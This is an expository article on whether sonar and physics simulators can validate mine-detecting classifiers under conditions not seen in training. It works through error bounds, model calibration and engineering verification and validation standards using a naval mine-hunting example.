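# When physics simulators can validate learned classifiers under conditions not seen in training

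## What a simulated test of a classifier is meant to show

A learned classifier sorts inputs into categories using rules fitted to labelled examples. Engineers normally estimate its error rate by running it on labelled examples kept out of the training. That estimate holds for inputs of the same kind. When conditions differ from those in the training data, a change known as distribution shift, the error rate may change too, often where nobody has labelled examples to measure it. A physics simulator can supply substitute examples. It computes what a sensor would record in a scene its user describes, so it can generate any number of labelled test cases for places no survey has visited. Whether the classifier's scores on those cases support a conclusion depends on the simulator, the classifier, and how strong the conclusion is.

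This problem is severe in mine hunting. A navy sends an underwater vehicle back and forth over the seabed with a synthetic aperture sonar (SAS), which combines echoes from many positions along its track into one high-resolution image. Automatic target recognition (ATR), software that decides whether a sonar or radar return shows an object of interest, then searches the images. In a typical arrangement, described by Williams in *Deep transfer learning across targets and sensors with SAS data*, a simple detector looks for concentrations of echo energy and cuts small "chips" out of each large image, which people label by hand to build the classifier's data. A mine appears on a chip as a bright highlight where the sound bounced off it, usually with a dark shadow behind. *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* reports small networks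 that matched or beat a human expert on SAS images collected at sea.

Suppose a navy has trained a classifier on SAS images from a sandy site, and it does well on other images from that site. The navy now wants to use it in a bay where the bottom is rippled in some places and muddy in others. It needs to know whether the classifier will work there, but it has few or no labelled images of mines from the bay.

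Navies face this question under time pressure. In April 2026, the US Navy awarded Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco software company, a contract worth up to $99.7 million for work on its mine-detection models. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reported the contract while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. A Domino executive gave the example of vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic and then sent to the strait. Updating a model for new mines used to take up to six months, and Domino says it now takes days. A sea trial of the updated model takes longer than that, so faster retraining makes navies rely more on tests that can run on a computer.

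### How much the seabed matters

*Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a US Navy SBIR call for research proposals, states that current ATR was made for uniform seabeds with little marine life and performs worse in cluttered coastal waters. *Effect of Seabed Type on Image Segmentation of an Underwater Object* (2025), from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, measures the effect of one such change in conditions. The researchers laid a mock-up cylinder on mud off Geoje and on sand off Busan, and collected 209 images on mud and 174 on sand with a side-scan sonar, a simpler instrument than SAS. They trained a network to mark which pixels belonged to the target's highlight. The score is the area where the marked and true pixels overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is perfect.

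| Training images | Score on mud | Score on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Mud only | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Sand only | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The network trained on mud scores 0.63 on mud and 0.34 on sand. Most of that drop comes from the sand itself, where the highlight barely stands out from the bottom and even a network trained on sand reaches only 0.41. The remaining 0.07 is the loss from training on mud instead of sand, and it is smaller than the spread across four training runs on different splits of the sand images, which scored from 0.26 to 0.47. In the running example, which goes from sand to mud, the network scores higher on mud than on the sand it was trained on. A test of the navy's classifier therefore has to predict separately how hard the new bottom is for any classifier and how much this classifier loses by having been trained on a different one.

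The two Korean sites also differed in depth, about 20 metres versus 12, so the seabed may not account for the whole difference in their results. The team also laid a target on rock, but dropped those images because there were few of them and the highlight was hard to tell from the rock. The rock seabed, probably the worst of the three, therefore has no score.

### Why real tests are scarce

*Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, by Blanford and Williams, says that getting more target images by experiment can be "prohibitively expensive". Sethuraman, Sheppard and colleagues (2024), for example, describe a civilian survey in *Machine Learning for Shipwreck Segmentation from Side Scan Sonar Imagery*. They chose a marine sanctuary in Lake Huron because it holds almost a hundred known wrecks, and five weeks of surveying over two years gave them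 286 labelled images covering 28 wrecks. They worked in late May and early June to limit the effect of the thermocline, a layer in which water temperature changes quickly with depth, and they stayed in port in bad weather. These were sensible precautions, but a test set collected this way represents good conditions.

Real data are also unbalanced. In *Utility of Modeling and Simulation in Data-Starved Scenarios*, Park, Williams and colleagues used lobster traps as targets because their sonar data contained so many. Even so, their classification experiment had only 745 chips of traps, compared with about 286,000 chips of clutter (everything that is not a target), from four American sites. About 85% of the traps came from one site, leaving roughly a hundred across the other three.

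The navy in the example would face the same imbalance in its bay. If it is confident that an area is clear, one survey yields thousands of chips of harmless seabed, enough to measure the classifier's false alarm rate there. Measuring how often the classifier finds a mine requires laying mines or dummies on the bottom. If the navy lays twenty dummies and the classifier finds eighteen, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Simulation is needed mainly to measure this detection rate.

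### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real targets that the classifier reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of clutter that it reports as targets. Neither is much use without the other, and accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless when targets are rare. On Park and colleagues' chips, a program that called everything clutter would be right about 99.7% of the time. A classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would find about 670 traps on the same chips and raise about 2,860 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. *Evaluation of image features for discriminating targets from false positives* (2019) describes this as a common fault in sonar, where detection methods with perfect or near-perfect accuracy still produce a high ratio of false positives.

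Both rates depend on the threshold, which is the score the operator requires before a chip counts as an alarm. For example, a classifier might give three mines scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four rocks scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds two of the three mines and raises a false alarm on one of the four rocks. With a threshold of 0.35, it finds all three mines, still with one false alarm. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under the curve, the AUC, summarizes the classifier's performance in one number.

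AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen mine scores higher than a randomly chosen rock, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses. Three mines and four rocks make twelve pairs. The first mine scores higher than all four rocks, and the other two each score higher than three, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83.

Now suppose that every score halves on mud. The order of the chips doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.83. But the highest-scoring mine now scores 0.45, so with the threshold left at 0.5 the classifier finds no mines. A simulated test could therefore predict the AUC in the bay exactly and still be no use for predicting how many mines the vehicle will miss.

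### What a sonar simulator computes

In the simulator that Park and colleagues describe, the user first supplies the object as a mesh of small triangles, which comes from a laser scan or, more conveniently, from a computer-aided design model. The user then chooses a seafloor texture, such as ripples, and a path for the vehicle. The program computes the sound that the seafloor and the triangles scatter back to the sonar at each point on the path. It outputs raw echo data in the same format as a real survey's, and the software used for real echoes turns the data into an image. A chip cut from that image goes to the classifier in the same way as a chip from a real survey.

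The user places the target in the simulated scene, so its label is exact and needs no manual annotation. *Improvement of automatic target recognition* presents a faster synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) simulator with the same advantage. It reproduces effects such as speckle (the grain that interfering echoes leave in an image), diffraction and focusing errors. Users can also insert a simulated target into a real image of the seabed to create "semisynthetic" data.

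First attempts at simulation tend to produce data that is too clean. Park and colleagues added background noise, a slightly wrong speed of sound, uncorrected motion of the sensor, and dents in the traps. They had no direct measurements of how large each of these should be, so they relied on engineering judgement and the statistics of existing sonar data.

### Training in simulation and testing in simulation

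Sonar researchers use such data for two purposes, which require very different things from the simulator. Barngrover, Kastner and Belongie already called both commonplace in their 2014 paper, *Semisynthetic Versus Real-World Sonar Training Data for the Classification of Mine-Like Objects*.

Flaws in simulated images are easier to catch when the images are used for training than when they are used for testing. If training images are unrealistic in some way that matters, the classifier comes out worse, a test on real images reveals it, and the engineers try something else. When the test images themselves are unrealistic, the score is wrong, and no later step would reveal the error before the classifier missed a mine. Sethuraman and colleagues make roughly this distinction. They accept simulation as a way to relieve the shortage of training data, but still want a test on real images before anyone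 deploys the system.

Using one simulator for both training and testing is worse still. Park and colleagues point out that ATR networks have enough capacity to exploit details as fine as the way a simulator calculates shadows. A network that has learned the simulator's shadows in training will score well on a test with the same shadows, but those shadows will not be present at sea. The difference between performance in simulation and in reality, the sim-to-real gap, would then be large, and the test would not reveal it.

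### Four claims

"The classifier passed in simulation" can stand behind several conclusions, and they need different amounts of support. From weakest to strongest:

- The test exposes a failure. The classifier misses simulated mines that lie between ripples, say. For this to be worth knowing, the scene has to be one that could occur, and the miss has to come from the ripples rather than from a fault in the simulated image. The navy can check with one dummy in one ripple field. A classifier that passes has shown very little, since the failure may lie in a scene nobody simulated.
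- The test ranks systems correctly. The navy has two classifiers and wants the better one for the bay. Both simulated scores can be far too high as long as the order is right. The order goes wrong when the simulator's errors favour one candidate, as overly crisp shadows would favour a classifier that relies on shadow edges.
- The test estimates the real error rate. Here the conclusion is a number: the classifier will miss 8% of the mines in the bay. The images have to be right in every respect the classifier responds to, and so does the mix of cases. Mines must appear at the distances, angles and patches of seabed that the vehicle will really meet, in the right proportions.
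- The test certifies performance in a condition nobody has measured. The number may be the same 8%, but no measurements of targets in the bay exist to compare it with. All the support has to come from other places, through validation (checking the simulator's predictions against measurements, for a stated use) and an argument that the accuracy found there carries over.

Success at one level is poor evidence of success at the next. A simulator might reveal a dozen real faults in a classifier and still misestimate its detection rate by twenty percentage points. With the halved scores described above, a ranking by AUC could still be correct even though the error rate would be wrong.

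The strongest claim is also the one that saves the most money, and people want to be able to make it. SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, funded measurements of echoes from underwater targets as ground truth for models. The models can then simulate targets "in other environments" and reduce the number or length of field tests. A related SERDP-ESTCP project on underwater munitions set out to use validated models to build large data sets for testing classifiers as well as training them. Its central hypothesis was that an object's surroundings alter its echo, which is why data from many environments would be useful, but also why it is hard to be sure the simulated data are right.

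### Shifts inside and outside the simulator

Whether a simulated test can support any of these claims depends largely on what has changed between the old site and the new one. Some changes, such as those in water depth, noise level, ripple height and vehicle motion, correspond to a setting in the simulator, so the navy can at least test their effects there. For example, it can raise the noise until the classifier fails and record the level at which that happens. It still needs to know which setting matches the bay, and the simulator has to be accurate at that setting, including in how it models the sound's path through the water.

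Other changes have no corresponding setting in the simulator. The method Park and colleagues used to compute echoes from an object's surface was developed for targets that sound does not penetrate. It therefore omits sound that enters a steel casing, makes it ring and comes out again, whatever noise and ripple settings the user chooses. Ten thousand simulated trials would all omit this sound, so close agreement among them would not be evidence that it doesn't matter.

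A simulator can be extended to vary conditions it previously left out, such as denting. The design models were of undamaged traps, but traps that have spent time in the ocean are battered. When Park and colleagues bent the simulated wire lattice by up to 2 centimetres, the simulated echoes resembled the measured ones much more closely. They could see the improvement because they had measured data from real traps. That comparison would not be possible for a mine type that nobody has imaged at sea.

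Marine growth is a harder case. In *Effects of Target Corrosion on Advanced EMI Signatures in Underwater Environments*, Steinhurst, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017) noted that most collections of munitions echoes leave out corroded or overgrown targets. They hung an inert artillery shell and a rocket warhead in the water for up to 16 weeks, then measured the echoes in a tank, turning each target through a full circle one degree at a time. The growth slightly changed the strength of the echoes but not their overall pattern across frequency and angle. This is reassuring for targets submerged for weeks, but the effect seems to be different over decades. Researchers on a later SERDP-ESTCP project expect the echo to differ increasingly from that of a clean target, and call the relationship "not well understood". The trade publication GlobalSpec reported on a team that found a weaker and altered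 echo from corroded bombs, enough that a sonar might miss or misclassify them.

Leaving marine growth out of the simulator probably matters little if the mines in the navy's bay were laid last month. But if they have been there since an old war, the simulated detection rate is for cleaner mines than the ones on the bottom, and no setting in the program will correct for that.

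## Mathematical limits on inferring real error from simulated error

Suppose the navy tests its classifier on simulated images of mines in the bay, and the classifier misses 5% of them. Several theorems bound the difference between that 5% and the share of real mines the classifier will miss. Each bound contains a term that depends on the real bay, so the theorems are most useful for identifying what the navy still has to learn there.

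### A bound based on the mix of cases

Weiss, Singer and Wornell (2023), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Underwater Acoustic Localization*, used one such bound for a neural network that locates a sound source from the signals at four underwater receivers. The bound also applies directly to a classifier.

Let q(x) be the probability that the simulator produces case x, and p(x) the probability that the vehicle meets that case in the bay. Let L(x) be the loss, which is 1 if the classifier misses the mine and 0 if it finds it. The simulated error is the sum of q(x)L(x) over all cases, and the real error is the sum of p(x)L(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

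real error − simulated error = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] L(x)

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the differences in the bracket add up to zero. Taking a constant away from L(x) therefore leaves the sum unchanged. Take away the simulated error, m, then multiply and divide by q(x):

real error − simulated error = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x) − 1] · [L(x) − m]

The right-hand side is now an average, over simulated cases, of a product of two quantities. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the square root of the first quantity's average square times the second's. The average square of L(x) − m is the variance of the simulated loss. The average square of p(x)/q(x) − 1 is the chi-square divergence of reality from simulation, which is zero when the two mixes of cases are identical and grows as they separate. So

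real error ≤ simulated error + √(variance of simulated loss × chi-square divergence)

The bound holds for any loss with finite variance, including the localization network's squared distance errors, because the argument does not depend on L being 0 or 1. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (Weiss, Lancho and colleagues, 2023) derives the same bound in a different way and adds a lower bound, which subtracts the same penalty from the simulated error.

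For a classifier with 5% simulated error, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and its square root is about 0.218. A divergence of 0.1, whose square root is about 0.316, adds at most 0.218 × 0.316, or about 7 percentage points, so the real error is at most about 12%. A divergence of 1 raises the limit to about 27%. These are the tightest limits possible given only the simulated error and the divergence, because a bay with that divergence reaches the limit exactly if it differs from the simulation only in having more of the mines that the classifier misses.

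Suppose the classifier misses every mine that lies between ripples, and these mines make up 1% of the simulated cases. They account for one of the five percentage points of simulated error. The other four come from the remaining 99% of cases, where the classifier misses about 4%. The table gives the real error and the bound for bays with different shares of rippled seabed.

| Share of real mines between ripples | Divergence | Real error | Upper bound |
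|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.16 | 9% | 14% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 23% | 47% |
| 50% | 24 | 52% | Over 100% |

At 20%, the real error is more than four times the simulated error, even though every simulated image was perfect and only the proportions were wrong. The bound is about twice the real error at 20% and is useless at 50%.

If the simulator never produces a condition that occurs in the bay, q(x) is zero where p(x) is not, and the divergence is infinite however rare the condition is. One overgrown mine in a thousand is enough, although it could raise the real error by only a tenth of a percentage point. The navy can still get a finite bound by treating such cases separately, but it needs someone who knows the bay to estimate what share of real mines lie outside everything the simulator can produce. If that share is at most 2%, those mines add at most two percentage points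 to the error.

### Why the penalty depends on real data

The simulator supplies q(x), the simulated error, and the variance, but it can't supply p(x). Weiss and colleagues state that the true distribution is unknown in their setting, and they offer the bound for cases where partial knowledge is enough to limit the divergence.

The size of the divergence depends on what is compared, and for raw sensor data it can be enormous. For the localization problem, Weiss and colleagues derive a formula for Gaussian signals with little noise. If the real channel carries ρ times the energy that the simulator predicts at some frequency, that frequency multiplies one plus the divergence by 1/[ρ(2 − ρ)]. A 10% excess at one frequency gives a divergence of only 0.01, but the same excess gives 1.7 at a hundred frequencies and more than 23,000 at a thousand. A sonar chip contains thousands of pixels, so small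 errors spread over all of them could make the bound useless even if the errors don't affect the classifier's output.

The penalty shrinks if one compares real and simulated data only on the features that the classifier uses, because summarizing data can never increase the divergence. The data can be summarized further, until only the classifier's losses are compared. For a right-or-wrong loss, the penalty then exactly equals the difference between the real and simulated error. This bound is as tight as possible, but computing it requires the real error, which is the quantity one is trying to infer.

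The localization experiment illustrates this. The researchers trained their network on signals from Bellhop, a program that traces rays of sound through a described ocean. They then tested it in a "true" environment, which was a second Bellhop simulation with a different sound-speed profile (the speed of sound at each depth). Accuracy declined gradually, and the bound was fairly close at both high and low noise levels. Because the true environment was simulated, they could run a million trials at each noise level and estimate the divergence numerically. With a million real trials and known source positions, they could simply average the errors and would not need a bound. Because Bellhop produced both environments, the experiment tested the effect of a wrong simulator setting but not of physics that the simulator leaves out.

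A modest number of real samples doesn't solve the problem either. A condition that occurs in one real case in a thousand but only one simulated case in a million adds about 1 to the divergence, which is enough to raise the bound from 5% to 27%. A set of a hundred real samples has about a 90% chance of including no example of that condition.

The navy can still work backwards from the miss rate it can accept. If that rate is 10%, the penalty can be at most five percentage points, which allows a divergence of about 0.053. A condition that makes up 1% of the simulated cases could then make up at most about 3.3% of the real ones. Someone who knows the bay's seabed may be able to judge whether ripples are rarer than that without having seen a mine there.

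A simpler precaution is to report the miss rate for each condition separately, here 100% between ripples and 4% elsewhere. If the simulated images within each condition are accurate, the real error is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each condition occurs in reality.

### When the labels differ

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, wanted a divergence that one could estimate without labels. They note that finite samples can't give accurate estimates of common measures of divergence unless one assumes something about the distributions. Their replacement looks only at differences that a classifier of the type in use could detect. Take any two such classifiers, and compare how often they disagree on simulated images with how often they disagree on real ones. Call the largest gap, over all pairs, D. Leaving out an allowance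 for sampling error, their bound is

real error ≤ simulated error + D + λ

λ is the smallest total error, simulated plus real, that any single classifier of that type could achieve. The proof compares the navy's classifier with the ideal classifier that achieves λ. On real images, the navy's classifier has an error rate no higher than the ideal classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D higher on real images than on simulated ones. On simulated images, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

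In principle the navy can estimate D from unlabelled survey images, by training further networks to tell real chips from simulated ones. But λ depends on the correct labels of the real images. Suppose that 10% of chips, both simulated and real, show a bright patch without a shadow, and that these patches are rocks in the simulator but mines sunk into the mud in the bay. If the images match perfectly, D is zero and comparing unlabelled images would not reveal the problem. Any classifier must still get these chips wrong in either the simulator or the bay, so λ is at least 10%. If an ideal classifier gets everything else right, the bound is 5% + 0 + 10% = 15%. The navy's classifier has a real error of 15% if it calls the patches rocks and makes all its simulated errors on other chips.

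Later work hasn't removed this unknown. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents impossibility theorems showing that neither a small divergence nor a small λ is sufficient on its own. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) gives a bound that replaces λ with a measure of how much the real and simulated labelling rules differ, which also requires real labels. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) points out that making λ small by allowing very flexible networks doesn't help much. When λ is zero, one form of the bound only guarantees that the real error is at most the simulated error plus the difference between the two errors.

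Getting enough data is harder in mine hunting than in most applications. The allowance for sampling error grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a rule the classifier can express. For a VC dimension of 1,000, about that of a linear rule with a thousand inputs, reducing the allowance below ten percentage points would take roughly 60 million unlabelled chips of each kind. Park and colleagues had fewer than 300,000, and neural networks are usually far more flexible than a linear rule.

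The other is that mines are rare. If they are as scarce as the traps in Park and colleagues' data, real mines could look nothing like the simulated ones and hardly change D, and a bound on overall error is as uninformative as accuracy. The navy could apply the bound to mines alone, but it would then need real chips it knew were mines.

### Tuned simulators and missing physics

The analysis so far treats the simulator as fixed, but in practice engineers calibrate it by adjusting its unknown settings until its output matches measurements. A good match is evidence that the simulator is accurate under conditions like those measured. It is much weaker evidence about new conditions, because a tuned setting can compensate for physics that the program gets wrong or leaves out.

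Suppose real echoes from a dummy mine 50 metres away are 6 decibels weaker than the simulated ones, so they have about a quarter of the energy. One engineer lowers the reflectivity of the simulated target by 6 decibels. Another raises the absorption of sound in the simulated water by 0.06 decibels per metre, which also comes to 6 decibels over the 100-metre round trip. The two simulators now match every measurement made at 50 metres equally well. At 150 metres, the first correction is still 6 decibels, but the second is 18. The simulated echoes therefore differ in energy by a factor of about sixteen, and a classifier might find the mine in one simulator and miss it in the other.

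Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave statisticians the standard way to describe the problem, and illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk. In simplified form, their model is

measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

where x stands for known conditions such as range, and θ for the settings to be tuned. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the difference between simulator and reality that remains after tuning. They treat it as an unknown smooth function and estimate it together with θ.

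The data can't separate θ from δ(x). For any θ, if δ(x) is defined as reality minus the simulator's output at that θ, then the simulator's output plus δ(x) fits reality perfectly. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), commentators raised this problem in the published discussion of the 2001 paper.

O'Hagan's later lecture *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015) illustrates the consequences with a toy example in which a machine turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line, work = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. The real machine also has friction, so its output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the line to unlimited data gives a β of 0.605 for efforts from 0.1 to 2, 0.565 for efforts from 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard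 deviation of 0.012, more than six standard deviations below the true value. Collecting more data shrinks the standard deviation without removing the error, so the user becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

At an effort of 20, the real machine produces 6.5 units of work, but extending the line fitted between 0.1 and 4 gives 11.3. A line with the correct efficiency of 0.65 is even further off, at 13. Both lines leave out friction, but the fitted line's wrong slope partly compensates for it. Finding the true value of a physical parameter therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast if the rest of the physics is incomplete.

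Adding δ(x) helps within the range of the data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, find the method unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. In O'Hagan's example, predictions at an effort of 1.5 improve as data accumulate, but more data between 0 and 4 don't improve predictions at an effort of 6, because they carry no information about the discrepancy there. Predicting for a new bay usually requires this kind of extrapolation.

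Parameters can also stay uncertain when the physics is right. *DART* (2026), a ray-tracing program for underwater sound, inferred the properties of a synthetic ocean from noisy acoustic data. When the fitting program matched the one that generated the data, it recovered the sound field with a median error of only 0.03 decibels. Five of the ocean's parameters were close to their true values, but the speed of sound at the surface remained uncertain. An error in that speed made almost no difference to the field in the test, but it could matter at another depth or range.

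### Using physical knowledge to constrain the discrepancy

Statisticians have responded by restricting the discrepancy. For the simple machine, O'Hagan required it to be zero at zero effort and to become more negative as effort increases, which is how friction behaves. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes Plumlee's method, which requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the changes in output that adjusting the parameters would cause. Roughly, this stops δ from representing effects that a change in θ could produce. Comparing several outputs at once also helps, according to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models*. In the echo example, measurements at 50 and 150 metres would be enough to choose between the two engineers.

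Other methods define the best parameter as the one that brings the simulator closest to the data on average. This gives a unique answer, but not necessarily the physically true one. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, compared this approach with their own, which requires the discrepancy at the true parameter value to have a stated average, zero by default. In one artificial example, the true parameter was 2.5 and the methods could choose any value from 1.5 to 3.5. With 61 observations, the closest-fit method was typically off by 0.80, the Kennedy-O'Hagan method by 0.54, and the new one by 0.01. The closest-fit method and the new one both matched the data well inside the fitted range, but the new method stayed closer to the truth outside it.

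The average discrepancy in that example is zero, so the new method used correct information. Li and Xiong also tried wrong values in another example, and their estimate stayed close to the truth. They then applied the method to multilayer mirrors for chip-making machines, where it accurately predicted behaviour at temperatures far above those in the fitted data. Extrapolation can therefore work, at least for a system with a few parameters and a discrepancy of a suitable form. A sonar simulator has many more places where an error could go unnoticed, and *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* warns that useful prior knowledge may be hard to obtain when the simulator is a black box.

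How much the navy can gain from such constraints depends on which part of the physics is uncertain. The absorption of sound in seawater can be calculated from measurable quantities such as temperature, salinity and frequency, so the second engineer can check whether an extra 0.06 decibels per metre is possible in that water. No comparable formula exists for how decades of marine growth on a steel casing change its echo, so the navy would need echoes from real overgrown mines. A few of those could also help correct the simulated miss rate.

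## Engineering standards for judging a simulator

Engineers who simulate aircraft, spacecraft and cars follow a common procedure for deciding when to trust the results. They start with verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and then move to validation, which compares its results with measurements. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulator for a stated use. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, call verification and validation the primary means of assessing a simulation's accuracy and reliability.

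### Stating the intended use

The navy begins by writing down what it wants from the simulator. The goal has to be specific enough to check, which "realistic images of the bay" is not. It could be to estimate one classifier's detection rate for two types of mine, on rippled sand and on mud, at depths of 10 to 30 metres, to within five percentage points. The engineers can then work out which measurements they need and how large an error they can tolerate.

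US defence policy ties accreditation to such a statement. DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024) sets the general rules, and DoD Manual 5000.102 (2024) covers simulation in operational and live-fire tests. Under the older *M&S for T&E Guidance* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, the agency that will use the simulator sets the criteria and makes its own assessment. It must tailor that assessment to "the specific intended use", so a simulator accredited for training sonar operators would need a new assessment before anyone used it to test a classifier. NASA's equivalent is its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), and the companion handbook (2026) adds an appendix on use statements and guidance on AI models.

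How a simulator is used also determines how much checking is worthwhile. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, bases the depth of the assessment on the possible harm to people and on how far the simulated results influence the decision. An error that hardly matters when choosing between two training runs could be unacceptable when the navy uses the simulated score to decide whether ships enter the bay.

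### Checking the program and its inputs

Engineers start by testing a simulator on problems with exact answers. For example, in unbounded water with a constant speed of sound and no absorption, sound spreads over a growing sphere, so the transmission loss (the weakening of sound along its path) is 20 log₁₀ r decibels at r metres, or 60 dB at one kilometre. A program that should handle this case but returns 63 dB contains a mistake, even if its images look convincing. The European Commission asks manufacturers to make such comparisons where they apply, and to search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic.

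Real bays have no exact solution to compare with, so the engineers estimate the numerical error by repeating the calculation with smaller steps. Suppose a program divides the water into steps of 4, 2 and then 1 metre, and predicts losses of 79.5, 73.5 and 72 dB. The first halving changes the answer by 6 dB and the second by 1.5 dB, a quarter as much. If the pattern continues, all further halvings together would change it by about another 0.5 dB, which the engineers can use as the numerical uncertainty of the 72 dB prediction.

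Nobody knows the sound-speed profile or the seabed exactly, so the engineers next rerun the program with each of these inputs varied over its plausible range. If uncertainty in the profile changes the loss by 1.6 dB and uncertainty in the seabed changes it by 1.2 dB, and the two are independent, together they contribute √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 dB.

None of this work involves measuring sound in the bay. A program with well-known inputs can solve the wrong equations almost perfectly.

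### The ASME comparison

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a widely used method for comparing simulations with measurements in its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009, reaffirmed 2021), known as V&V 20. The standard was written for fluid flow and heat, but its arithmetic applies equally to sound.

Suppose the program predicts a loss of 72 dB and a hydrophone measures 75 dB, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 dB. The prediction equals the true loss plus three errors: one from the model's physics, one from the numerical solution and one from the inputs. The measurement equals the true loss plus its own error. Subtracting the measurement from the prediction removes the unknown true loss:

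prediction − measurement = model error + numerical error + input error − measurement error

The left-hand side is −3 dB. The engineers don't know the last three errors, but they have estimated their typical sizes. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.5² + 2² + 1²) = √5.25 ≈ 2.3 dB

The model error therefore lies between about −5.3 and −0.7 dB. The model seems to underestimate how much sound is lost along the path, so it predicts that 1.2 to 3.4 times the actual energy arrives. Perhaps it omits scattering from a rough surface or absorption in the mud, but a single measurement can't identify the cause.

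The evidence that the model is missing anything is also modest. If the 2.3 dB is a standard uncertainty and the errors follow a bell curve, the interval has only about a 68% chance of containing the model error. Doubling its width raises the chance to about 95%, but the wider interval runs from −7.6 to +1.6 dB, which includes zero. The inputs account for 4 of the 5.25 units under the square root, so the navy would reduce the uncertainty more by surveying the water and the seabed than by buying a better hydrophone.

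Passing every model whose interval includes zero would reward poor knowledge of the inputs, which widens the interval. If the navy knew the bay so badly that the inputs contributed 6 dB of uncertainty, the interval would run from −9.1 to +3.1 dB, and the same model would pass. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that validation under V&V 20 estimates the model error and is not a pass/fail exercise. Whether an error of 3 dB is acceptable depends on the use.

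With repeated measurements, the engineers can compare whole distributions. William Oberkampf and Christopher Roy, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, favour a metric equal to the area between the cumulative distributions of simulated and measured values. For two samples of equal size, this is the average gap between paired values after sorting both samples. If the simulator predicts a loss of 75 dB three times and the measured losses are 72, 75 and 78 dB, the averages agree, but the gaps are 3, 0 and 3 dB, so the metric is 2 dB. The spread matters because a classifier may miss mines only on days when the loss reaches 78 dB.

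### From decibels to decisions

The same error in simulated transmission loss can change a classifier's output or leave it unchanged, depending on the background, because the classifier responds to a pattern of highlight and shadow. Suppose the classifier reports a mine only when the highlight is at least 10 dB above the background, and the simulator predicts highlights 14 and 20 dB above it for two mines. If the real loss is 3 dB greater in each direction, both echoes come back 6 dB weaker. If the background is engine noise, the extra loss doesn't affect it, so the highlights are only 8 and 14 dB above it and the classifier misses the first mine. If the background consists of echoes from the surrounding seabed, those also weaken by 6 dB, and the classifier finds both mines as predicted.

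The same 3 dB error can therefore change one decision and have no effect on another. A model could also predict exactly 75 dB and still get the shape of the shadow wrong.

The navy can avoid this problem by applying the ASME comparison to the classifier's output. The European Commission lists detection rate among the quantities that manufacturers may compare. Suppose the simulated detection rate is 96% and the classifier finds eighteen of twenty real dummies, or 90%. The difference is 6 percentage points, and the standard uncertainty of the measured rate alone is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 6.7 points. The simulator's error is then between about −1 and +13 points, before counting any other uncertainty. The navy specified five points in its statement of use. Measuring a 90% detection rate to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 dummies.

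### Domain of validity and extrapolation

These comparisons apply only to the conditions of the experiment. ASME limits V&V 20 to these conditions, which it calls "validation points", and leaves the simulator's accuracy anywhere else, even between two validation points, to engineering judgement. Engineers combine many validation points into a domain of validity, the range of conditions in which they have checked the simulator against measurements. They then decide whether the new use lies inside it.

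A list of ranges can make that domain look larger than it is. Suppose the navy has compared simulated and measured echoes at 10 and 30 metres on sand, but only at 10 metres on mud. Its records might list this as "10 to 30 metres, sand and mud", which includes 30 metres on mud even though nobody has measured that combination.

The problem grows quickly with the number of conditions. If engineers start from one baseline and push each of six conditions, such as depth and ripple height, to its limit while holding the other five fixed, they get seven validation points. The region enclosed by these points fills only 1/720 of the box defined by the six ranges (for n conditions the fraction is 1/n!). Almost every combination in the box is therefore an extrapolation, even though each individual value lies within its tested range.

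Whether the new conditions introduce new physics also matters. Going from 20 to 25 metres on the same sand probably doesn't, but a mine sinking into mud does, because sound then has to pass through sediment to reach it. A simulator's accuracy for mines lying on the seabed is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy for buried ones.

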